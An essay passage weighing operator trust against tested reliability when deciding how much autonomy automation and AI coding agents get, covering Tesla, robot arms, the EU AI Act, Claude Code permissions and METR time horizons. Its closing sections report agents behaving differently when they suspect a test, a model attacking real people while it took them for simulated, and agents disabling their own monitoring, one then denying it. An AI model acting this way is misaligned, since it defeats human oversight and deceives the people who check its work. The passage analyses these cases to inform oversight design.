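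The message is defensible for a short stretch, since a drowsy driver may well be safer with FSD than without it for the two minutes before the next exit. Over an hour, the driver is more likely to fall asleep. The *Driver Drowsiness Warning* page of Tesla's manual gives better advice, which is to take a break.

According to the same page, the drowsiness warning works only while self-driving is off. A warning based on steering would have to stop once the car steers, because the driver's steering no longer provides any evidence of drowsiness. A car that takes over because of this signal therefore loses it, and needs a camera or some other check to tell whether the driver has recovered.

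### When workload and trust conflict

Overloaded operators may accept more from a machine without trusting it more, as the aviators studied by Ranes and colleagues seem to have done. As with the operator on the phone, a system that infers trust from behaviour may mistake this strain for confidence and give the machine more autonomy just when nobody is checking it.

A system that asks people about their trust may make the opposite mistake. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, trust ratings fell under overload with all three agents, perhaps because help with one task at a time wasn't enough. A system that divided control by those ratings would have tended to withdraw help when people had the most to do.

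A workload reading helps with both errors, especially alongside a record of how the same operator behaves when work is quiet. If the operator lets 60% of the arm's lifts go ahead in a quiet hour and 90% in a busy one, the 60% is the better evidence of trust.

A workload gate needs different information, which is how likely the machine is to succeed at each task it could take. Suppose an overloaded operator is moving wet glasses and sorting cutlery, and the arm drops half of the wet glasses but sorts 99% of the cutlery correctly. The arm should take the cutlery. If the arm is unfit for both tasks, it is better to reduce the operator's work by slowing the conveyor belt or calling a second person. Similarly, a drowsy driver should stop to rest if the car is unfit to take over.

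Even a capable machine may reduce an operator's workload very little if the operator distrusts it. If sorting cutlery takes 20 seconds of every minute, and the operator spends 15 seconds checking the arm's sorting, the handover frees only 5 seconds. The system can't predict this from the arm's success rate or from a workload reading taken before the handover. It would have to predict how much checking the operator is likely to do, and an estimate of trust could help with that.

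## The case for trust: acceptance, authority and accountability

Four arguments support letting operator trust determine how much a machine may do. The most practical is that an operator who distrusts a machine can waste most of its help by checking everything it does, and can often switch it off. The other three concern what operators know, what they are accountable for, and who should decide how they work.

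### Automation that people switch off

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, checked the settings of cars brought to dealers for servicing. It reported in 2017 that front crash prevention was on in 93% of the cars that had it, but that systems to keep the car in its lane were on in only 51%. Nearly half of the lane systems were therefore off and could not prevent crashes. Annoyance probably explains much of the difference, because crash prevention rarely does anything noticeable, while a lane system may beep or tug at the wheel several times in one trip.

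An allocation that would perform worse if everyone used it can therefore perform better in practice. Suppose one way of sharing work with a robot arm would save a warehouse $100 a day for each operator who uses it, but half the operators switch the arm off. A more cautious arm would save $80, but nine in ten operators keep it on. The average saving per operator is $50 with the first arm and $72 with the second. If matching autonomy to trust kept the arm switched on, it could work better than a more accurate rule that people refused to use. All 16 students in Li and Zhang's rescue game preferred the robots that tracked their trust, although those robots also gave explanations.

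But designers can also win acceptance without estimating anyone's trust, by giving people a small say in the result. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, paid people to forecast students' test results and let them choose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points.

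Asking permission before a handover also helps. In the experiment with Army aviators, Vogl and colleagues found that voluntary handovers improved both trust and understanding of the situation compared with imposed ones. The trust benefit appeared in where the aviators looked, not in their questionnaire answers, and only the result for fuel management remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Asking permission had no significant effect on overall workload. Vogl and colleagues recommend asking by default and imposing handovers only in emergencies.

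People can accept a machine that takes control without asking. In the simulated rescue by Chiou and colleagues, trust averaged 4.71 out of 5 among people whose robot could switch modes by itself and 4.39 among people who did all the switching, but the difference was not significant. Trust in the self-switching robot rose from 4.6 to 4.9 over five runs. An alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen announced every switch, and the operator could always switch back.

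These results support a veto, which lets the operator refuse or stop a particular action and can only reduce the machine's autonomy. A trust gate changes what the machine may do from then on, and can increase its autonomy as well as reduce it. An operator whose trust opens the gate permits lifts they have never considered, perhaps without knowing it.

People can keep a veto over a capable machine and still benefit from its abilities. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes an experiment in which people correctly identified a significantly larger share of targets when the automation needed their consent to act, or acted unless they vetoed it, than under manual control.

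Operators can have a say in the settings too. A simple rule would be

autonomy = the lower of the limit that tests support and the limit that the operator has chosen

A nervous operator could then make the arm wait for approval before every lift, and a relaxed one could let it handle on its own every kind of glass it had passed tests on. Neither could let it work alone on glasses it kept dropping, whereas Tesla drivers could switch on Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for.

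### When distrust is a warning

Operators sometimes distrust a machine because they know something it doesn't measure. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, a consideration that was not among the system's inputs. He also had doubts about the new system, and ground radar showed no missiles. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

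Vogl and colleagues also give the example of Neil Armstrong, who overrode the automated descent during the first Moon landing in 1969. The computer was steering towards a field of boulders that it could not detect. Armstrong saw them and flew on to smoother ground, while the computer continued to help him control the craft. He distrusted the landing site but not the computer as a whole. A single score for his trust in the computer would therefore have been little use, but the power to override it was essential.

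Operators' distrust can be wrong, though people naturally remember the times when it was right. In Lee and Moray's simulated dairy, operators stayed in manual control even as doing so led to a catastrophic failure. Distrust should therefore count as evidence, and its value depends on how often it comes before failures and how often before successes.

Suppose a robot arm fails on 10% of lifts, and an attentive operator feels uneasy before 60% of the failures and 15% of the successes. The chance of failure is then 31% when the operator feels uneasy and 5% when they don't. Say a check costs 1 dollar and prevents half of the failures. For a 50-dollar glass, the check is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure exceeds 4%, so the arm should be checked even when the operator feels calm. Unease is a reason to check more thoroughly or to move the glass by hand.

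With a 20-dollar glass, the break-even point rises to 10%, and the attentive operator's calm would justify skipping the check. But an operator who is on the phone feels no unease either, and for them the chance of failure is still 10%. The system often can't tell a calm operator from a distracted one. Unease is easier to interpret, because the operator must at least have been thinking about the arm. A designer can therefore let distrust trigger a check without letting trust remove one. This adds some needless checks, but each costs only a dollar, much less than a broken glass.

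### Who takes the blame

In March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software failed to predict that she would cross its path. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Vasquez's inattention, and also criticised Uber for failing to guard against the complacency that comes with watching automation. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

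Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the person closest to it can absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and that this protects the system and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. The Uber case fits only partly, because Vasquez could have watched the road, though the company had given her a job that people are known to do badly.

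It seems unfair to hold someone accountable for the actions of a machine that they would not have let act. Limiting a robot to what its operator trusts it to do does not necessarily solve this problem, because an operator can trust a robot to do something without consenting to it. For example, an operator may trust an arm with wine glasses and still want it to ask first, because the glasses belong to a customer and the operator will have to explain any breakage. With a hidden gate, the operator may not find out that the arm has stopped asking until something breaks.

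The gate can also increase the blame a trusting person takes. In the earlier example, Ana's robot arm stopped prompting her and broke twice as many glasses as Ben's. If their employer holds each operator responsible for breakages, Ana takes twice as much blame as Ben, even though she never agreed to the change.

Philosophers and lawyers discuss this problem under the name "meaningful human control", a phrase a British campaign group introduced in 2013 in the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control. The system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. It must also be possible to trace the system's actions to at least one person who understands its abilities and recognises their own responsibility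 for what it does.

A trust gate can fail both conditions. It responds to the operator's attitude, which may be unrelated to the reason for caution, such as a wet glass. And if nobody knows that the arm has stopped requesting approval, nobody has accepted responsibility for the lifts that follow. But neither condition requires a person to approve every action. The F-16's recovery system can take control from an unconscious pilot and still meet both, as long as the people who designed and approved it are accountable for how it behaves.

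An operator can fairly share that responsibility only if they know what the machine may do and how often it fails, agree to supervise it on those terms, and have the time and power to stop it. An operator with two seconds to stop a lift may be able to take responsibility for one arm, but not for 20 at once.

Giving operators more information also has drawbacks. In the aviators' experiment, a display that continuously showed what the automation was doing, and why, increased workload and worsened their understanding of the situation. Vogl and colleagues suggest using such displays in training or on request. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, note that showing people more of an aid's reasoning usually helps them judge when to use it, but can also make them more inclined to agree with it. They found that letting people choose how much to see did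 not improve accuracy over a fixed setting, so giving operators a say in the settings does not always lead to better decisions, though it may be worth doing for other reasons.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

European law has turned some of these ideas into duties. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the design must enable overseers to:

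- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

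When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date is for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the second is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys.

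Article 14 effectively gives overseers a veto. It treats reliance only as a hazard, and a gate that gave a system more freedom as its overseer relied on it more would make automation bias more dangerous. But being aware of the bias may not help much. In the photograph experiments by Fügener and colleagues, people who knew the classifier's overall accuracy still couldn't tell which photographs they would get wrong. Similarly, someone who knows they tend to agree with a machine too often still has to work out which of its answers to reject.

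### Choosing how much to delegate

Skilled workers normally decide which parts of a job to do themselves and which to hand over. A system that reassigns tasks based on its estimate of a worker's trust takes that decision away, even if the estimate is accurate. This is a reason to care what operators want, but it favours adaptable automation, in which the operator changes the level of automation, over trust-gated control.

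The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) summarises Calhoun's review of adaptable and adaptive automation. Studies that compared the two generally found that adaptable automation was better for workload and performance, and that people preferred it, but Calhoun noted that few such studies existed. One likely reason is that people who change the level of automation themselves can anticipate the change and prepare for it. The main drawback is still that changing the level gives a busy operator an extra task.

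Calhoun had helped run some of the experiments herself. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes one in which people supervised several simulated drones. In some trials, software changed the level of automation for analysing images according to how well the person was performing. In others, people could change it themselves at any time. When they had control, they did slightly better at a separate task of noticing changes but took slightly longer to analyse the images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that choosing the level kept people more alert but also added to their work.

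Highly extraverted participants tended to choose the highest level of automation, at which the system went ahead unless they vetoed its recommendation, while less extraverted participants tended to choose a level that required their consent. Letting operators choose the level can accommodate both groups without anyone measuring their personalities or their trust.

*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, reports less encouraging results. Half the participants could press a button to automate a tracking task for ten seconds. Each of the others received the same schedule of automation as one of these participants but had no control over it. The people with the button did worse at managing resources and reported a higher workload. Because the schedules were matched, the most likely cause is the effort of deciding when to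 press the button. Workload was also higher with the button than in a separate experiment where participants' brain activity triggered the automation, though performance did not differ significantly.

The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if the burden comes from the number of decisions. Each press of the button gave only ten seconds of automation, so people had to keep deciding, whereas the drone supervisors could leave a level in place for as long as they liked. Designers can reduce the burden further with what the National Academies call a playbook, a set of ready-made behaviours for the operator to choose from. Studies have found that this reduces workload. A similar design for the US Air Force let operators switch between manual control and spoken commands for whole series of tasks, and the nineteen drone operators who reviewed it found it promising.

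Operators may still choose badly, as they did in the simulated dairy. If the machine does the job better, preferring manual control wastes money or makes the work less safe. A company can respond by showing operators the results or by setting a minimum level of automation for high-stakes tasks. Both are more open than adjusting the level without telling them.

In other experiments that Ruff and Calhoun describe, people handled two consecutive tasks better when both had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. With mismatched levels, they seemed to lose track of which parts they had to do themselves. A trust gate that adjusted each task separately could cause the same confusion, especially if it didn't announce its adjustments.

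### Trust among air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers offer perhaps the best example of trust shaping how people share work. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed two UK operations rooms and interviewed controllers. Controllers work in regular teams called watches, so they get to know each other's habits. With an experienced colleague whose style they know well, they may rely on some unspoken agreements about handing over aircraft and take shortcuts that move aircraft through faster and with less fuel. With a newly qualified or unfamiliar colleague, they state their intentions explicitly and work more formally.

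Here, greater trust does lead to fewer precautions, as it seems to with a trust gate. But the controller who relaxes the procedure does so knowingly, can return to the formal one at once, and has watched the colleague handle the same kind of traffic many times. Trust also operates within limits that the institution sets. Controllers must train and qualify for each sector of airspace before they may control it, however well liked they are, and in the UK they must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling to stay qualified. A controller who has never met a colleague can still trust the process that qualified that colleague.

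Controllers treat their software in a similar way. One tool predicts conflicts between aircraft from the clearances controllers have issued. Controllers learn from experience and from each other which unusual cases to double-check, and they compare one tool with another when in doubt. They are also trained never to base a decision on tools alone, however much they trust them. The study is a short account without figures, so it can't show how safe the shortcuts between colleagues are or how often distrust of a tool is justified.

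Procter and Rouncefield expect AI agents to enter this work in one of two ways. An agent might control a sector while a human supervises and steps in if necessary, or the human might control it while the agent recommends actions. They warn that only supervising could erode controllers' skills. It could also weaken the human veto, because a controller who rarely directs traffic may not recognise a bad instruction in time.

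### When a veto is hollow

Defenders of trust can reasonably reply that a formal veto is of little use if exercising it is difficult or gets people into trouble. Polish job centres once used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the software's choice, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. They had little time to reconsider each case, and some feared trouble with their supervisors. The figure alone doesn't prove that these pressures kept clerks from using the veto, because they may often have agreed with the software.

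The threat of discipline gives employees a strong reason not to disagree with an algorithm, even when they technically can. In 2023, the health news outlet STAT reported that a UnitedHealth subsidiary wanted its employees to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted, and that employees who departed from the predictions risked discipline. UnitedHealth denied that the algorithm decided what it would cover.

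Even a small penalty for stopping the arm can discourage an operator from intervening. Suppose the arm is about to lift a wet 50-dollar wine glass, which it has a 50% chance of dropping. Letting it continue has an expected cost of 25 dollars, compared with 3 dollars if the operator moves the glass by hand. But if the operator loses 5 dollars of a productivity bonus for each stop and nothing for a broken glass, they will probably let the arm continue.

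This problem also affects a trust gate. A gate that infers trust from how seldom the operator intervenes will treat fear of losing the bonus as confidence and give the arm more autonomy. A gate based on what operators say about their trust might do better, because it could respond to distrust that they didn't dare to express by pressing the button. This is probably the best remaining reason to measure trust at work, but it justifies only more checks when trust is low. It also requires operators to believe that their answers won't count against them, and they may have little reason to believe this if their employer punishes people for stopping the arm.

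A more direct approach is to make the veto easy to use. Operators shouldn't have to justify each stop or lose pay for it, and the arm should wait long enough for a person to react. The company can then test the veto by telling operators that the arm will sometimes attempt a bad lift on purpose, and occasionally having it do so with a worthless glass. If operators stop 80 of 100 such lifts, the veto offers real protection. If they stop only 10, the company shouldn't rely on it to prevent breakages or blame operators for the bad lifts they miss.

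## User trust or tested reliability as grounds for an AI agent's permissions

A coding agent runs commands on its user's computer. Most of these are harmless, such as listing the files in a folder, but the agent could also delete the wrong folder or publish a private file. The user often decides what the agent may do without asking, and may allow more once it has worked well for a while. These permissions could instead depend on the agent's evaluated reliability, which is its record in tests or in use.

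### Prompts, rules and automated review

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, offers four main ways to give permission:

- With a prompt, the agent shows the user an action and waits for them to approve or reject it.
- A standing rule lets a certain kind of action through without a prompt. Users can write one in a settings file or click "don't ask again".
- Under full auto-approval, the agent carries on without asking unless the user interrupts.
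- With automated review, software checks each action, lets safe ones go ahead and blocks risky ones. After a block, the agent looks for another way or asks the user.

The same arrangements could cover messages and payments. An agent might show its user every email before sending it, or have a standing rule that lets it spend up to 20 dollars at a named shop. Messages and payments are harder to undo than most changes to code, but they are still a small part of what agents do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Nearly half were software engineering, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

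Standing rules can permit far more than they seem to. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Only 5% had allowed every command, but another 43% had allowed a general-purpose tool such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

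As with Tesla's Autopilot, people who trust the system switch more of it on. The result resembles trust-gated control, even though no software estimates trust, because the users who are least worried about the agent give it more freedom.

### What users do with experience

Anthropic's usage study, published in February 2026, compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

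These figures could reflect growing complacency. Someone who has had hundreds of uneventful sessions may stop checking, as Muir and Moray's operators monitored the pump less when they trusted it more. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarized the study as finding that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

Anthropic instead interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which would be hard to do if they had stopped paying attention.

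The rise in interruptions counts against the most pessimistic version of the complacency reading, but it doesn't show that people intervene more overall. Rejecting a prompt is also an intervention, and full auto-approval removes the prompts. Suppose a new user sees ten prompts per turn, rejects 3% of them, and interrupts 5% of turns. That is about 0.35 interventions per turn. An experienced user on full auto-approval who interrupts 9% of turns intervenes 0.09 times per turn, about a quarter as often.

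Users also interrupt for fairly mundane reasons. In 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the user interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7%, the user had already received enough help. If these shares also hold for experienced users, those users interrupt to correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns.

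Other explanations fit the same figures. Claude Code required approval for each action by default at the time, so some people may have wanted to give it more autonomy from the start but taken a while to change the setting. People who disliked the agent may have left before reaching 750 sessions. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

Data from Anthropic's own staff provide some evidence that greater freedom can be justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff may have trusted the agent more because it had improved and needed less correction. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and staff would also have intervened less if they had become complacent.

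Elsewhere, oversight was thinner where the work was harder. Among the agents that customers had built, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. (Claude Code partly made up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.)

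To tell whether users are monitoring an agent or have become complacent, someone has to check whether they step in when it is about to do damage. Counting approvals and interruptions is not enough to distinguish the two.

### Whether people catch a dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published data on this question when it made automated review the default on its subscription plans for individuals and small teams. Users were approving 97% of permission prompts, which could be appropriate if 97% of the commands were safe. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. Plans are easier to judge than single commands and come up less often. People may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference in rates isn't purely about danger.

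A more direct test used 1,053 paid professional testers. They did coding tasks in an environment set up for the study, knowing that someone was evaluating them but not what for. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing harmful. The automated check judged the same commands:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
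|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed the same.

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, or about 5%. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check alone.

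Whether a prompt is still worth having depends on how much damage a command could do. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and would do 1,000 dollars' worth of damage, and reading a prompt takes 20 cents' worth of a developer's time. If developers catch dangerous commands at the testers' average rate, each prompt prevents 13.6 cents of damage on average, less than it costs. The check prevents 89 cents, and adding a prompt to it prevents only about half a cent more. If the damage would be 100,000 dollars, the added prompt prevents about 57 cents and is worth the developer's time, even though people catch so few dangerous commands.

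This may help explain why Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Someone examining one important change may also pay closer attention than someone answering their sixtieth prompt of the afternoon. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people examine bigger decisions more carefully, though the experiment did not test this.

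The 13.6% figure may not hold for human oversight in general. Anthropic, which sells the product, commissioned the study. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed the files. A developer whose own work is at risk may read commands more carefully, or may trust a familiar agent and read less. The experiment tested people who approve commands one by one, not the experienced users who let the agent run and watch, so the dispute over the February figures remains open.

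The 89% also doesn't measure how often the check blocks something safe. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, but that figure doesn't separate correct blocks from needless ones. Outside testers have found harmful actions that the check missed, including some after Anthropic improved it.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This comparison is closer to real work than the experiment, but much less controlled. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

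Still, the gap in the experiment is so large that frequent prompts are hard to defend as the main protection against dangerous commands. The case for automated review also rests on measured performance, not on how users feel about it. However, those measurements cover only the reliability of the check and leave open how reliable the agent is.

### What a time horizon would permit

The time horizon, a popular measure of what agents can do, comes from the nonprofit evaluator METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long a task takes a human expert. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. This does not mean the agent can work unattended for two hours, and it usually finishes much faster than a person would.

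In March 2025, the best AI models could finish tasks that take a person about an hour. By November 2026, the most advanced models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of nearly five hours at 50% success. In its usage study, Anthropic compared this estimate with its own data from Claude Code, where even very long turns lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledged that the two figures are not directly comparable, but concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang".

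For permissions, the trouble with that argument is the 50%. Few people would let an agent handle payments if it got half of them wrong. METR estimates horizons by fitting a curve that can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 20 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours, which makes k about 0.86. On the same curve, its 99% horizon is about 6 minutes and its 99.9% horizon is about 24 seconds.

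Those last two figures only illustrate how steep the requirement is. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape for tasks this short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fits a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and finds that tasks that take a human 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. An extrapolated horizon of 6 minutes falls within that range.

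A horizon is also an average over different tasks. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks the agent always completed could safely delegate those. A user who knew only the horizon would have to either refuse all of the tasks or accept many failures.

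Completing a task is not the same as avoiding harm. An agent that gives up and reports the problem has failed, but may have done no damage. Another might succeed at tidying a disk by deleting files the user needed. To justify a permission, a company would have to count harmful actions separately from failures, for each kind of action the permission covers.

Testing an agent's reliability is feasible for common actions. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent does harm in fewer than one case in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no harm. A company can run these quickly by using thousands of copies of the agent at once. Making the trials resemble real use is harder.

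### Tests that fall behind

As agents improve, evaluators run out of tasks that are difficult enough. METR (2026) noted in January that its expanded set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. METR had measured human completion times for only five of the set's 31 long tasks. By May, it was warning that estimates above 16 hours from that set were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Experts must grade every answer in a test like this, so nobody can run it 30,000 times.

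The human times used in the measurement are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in them. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Such an error would have little effect on forecasts of progress, but it would matter a lot if a horizon were used as a limit.

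Test results may also not carry over to ordinary work. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas a real request may depend on last week's conversation with a colleague. OpenAI has reported that its models do less well on tasks its own employees assign than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios depend on which tasks employees choose, but for an employer deciding what an agent may do, results from its own work are more relevant.

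### Agents that suspect a test

An AI agent, unlike a robot arm, might behave differently when it is being inspected. Developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that models sometimes performed differently depending on whether they were being monitored.

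A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic, the share of audit transcripts in which readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. That share was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for saying almost nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

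How much an agent changes its behavior when it suspects a test matters more than how often it suspects one. Suppose a hypothetical agent does something harmful in 0.1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 1% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the measured rate is 0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 1%, or about 0.14%. If it suspects one in only 10% of real sessions, the rate there is 0.91%, more than six times as high. If the agent behaved the same either way, the two rates would match however often it suspected a test.

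Suspicion that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, the model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think the situation isn't real.

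A bad test result is a stronger reason to withhold a permission than a good result is to grant one. Records of actual use add to the evidence from tests, because they show what the agent did when its actions had real consequences. These records exist only after someone has let the agent act, which is a reason to grant permissions gradually, starting with actions that are easy to undo.

### Instructions taken as permission

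An agent can be very good at its task and still misjudge what it has permission to do. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of them then denied having done so. Both agents were doing coding work inside the company that Zorz's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes as routine. OpenAI did not rank the incidents among its most severe. It suggested that the agents might only have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

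Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a success rate can miss unauthorised actions. A test of whether the agent finished its coding task could have counted both as successes, because the monitoring was not part of the task. An evaluation for permissions would need tasks in which the easiest route involves something the user never authorised, and would have to record whether the agent took that route.

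User trust would do no better here. A user sees the finished work and has little reason to suspect that the agent switched something off, particularly if it denies doing so. Whatever the agent's permissions are based on, it must not be able to tamper with the records and controls that enforce them. Otherwise it could expand its own permissions without becoming more reliable, and it would be judged on its own reports.

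### Levels and certificates

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of agent autonomy by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work, an approver is consulted only at certain points, and an observer just watches. They also suggest certificates that would state the highest level at which an agent may work in a given setting. One way to determine that level would be to find the least user involvement the agent needs to meet a set standard of accuracy.

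Certifying an agent to work under an approver has an advantage over relying on a time horizon, because it tests the agent and the user together. Its weakness is that the agent is only as safe as the approver's decisions, and the paid testers approved six in seven dangerous commands. A certificate based on tests with fresh, attentive approvers would overstate the agent's safety at a company whose staff answer hundreds of prompts a day.

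Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose describing each agent by its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, and generality. Such a profile could distinguish an agent that only schedules meetings from one that manages a company's servers, even if neither asks for approval. It would help a regulator decide which agents need the most testing, but it doesn't show how often they fail.

Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because the risk to people grows with autonomy. On that view, no test result could justify removing the human entirely, so any graded scheme of permissions would have to stop short of full autonomy.

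In its February study, Anthropic took almost the opposite position. It opposed rules that would make people approve every action, and recommended asking whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene, much as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to interrupt a system. Anthropic gains commercially if its agents can run for longer without approval, but its later experiment supports the point about prompts. The recommendation has no pass mark, so "able to intervene" could mean little more than that a stop button exists. A regulator could set a pass mark by planting harmless errors, like the robot arm's deliberate bad lifts, and requiring supervisors to stop a certain share of them.

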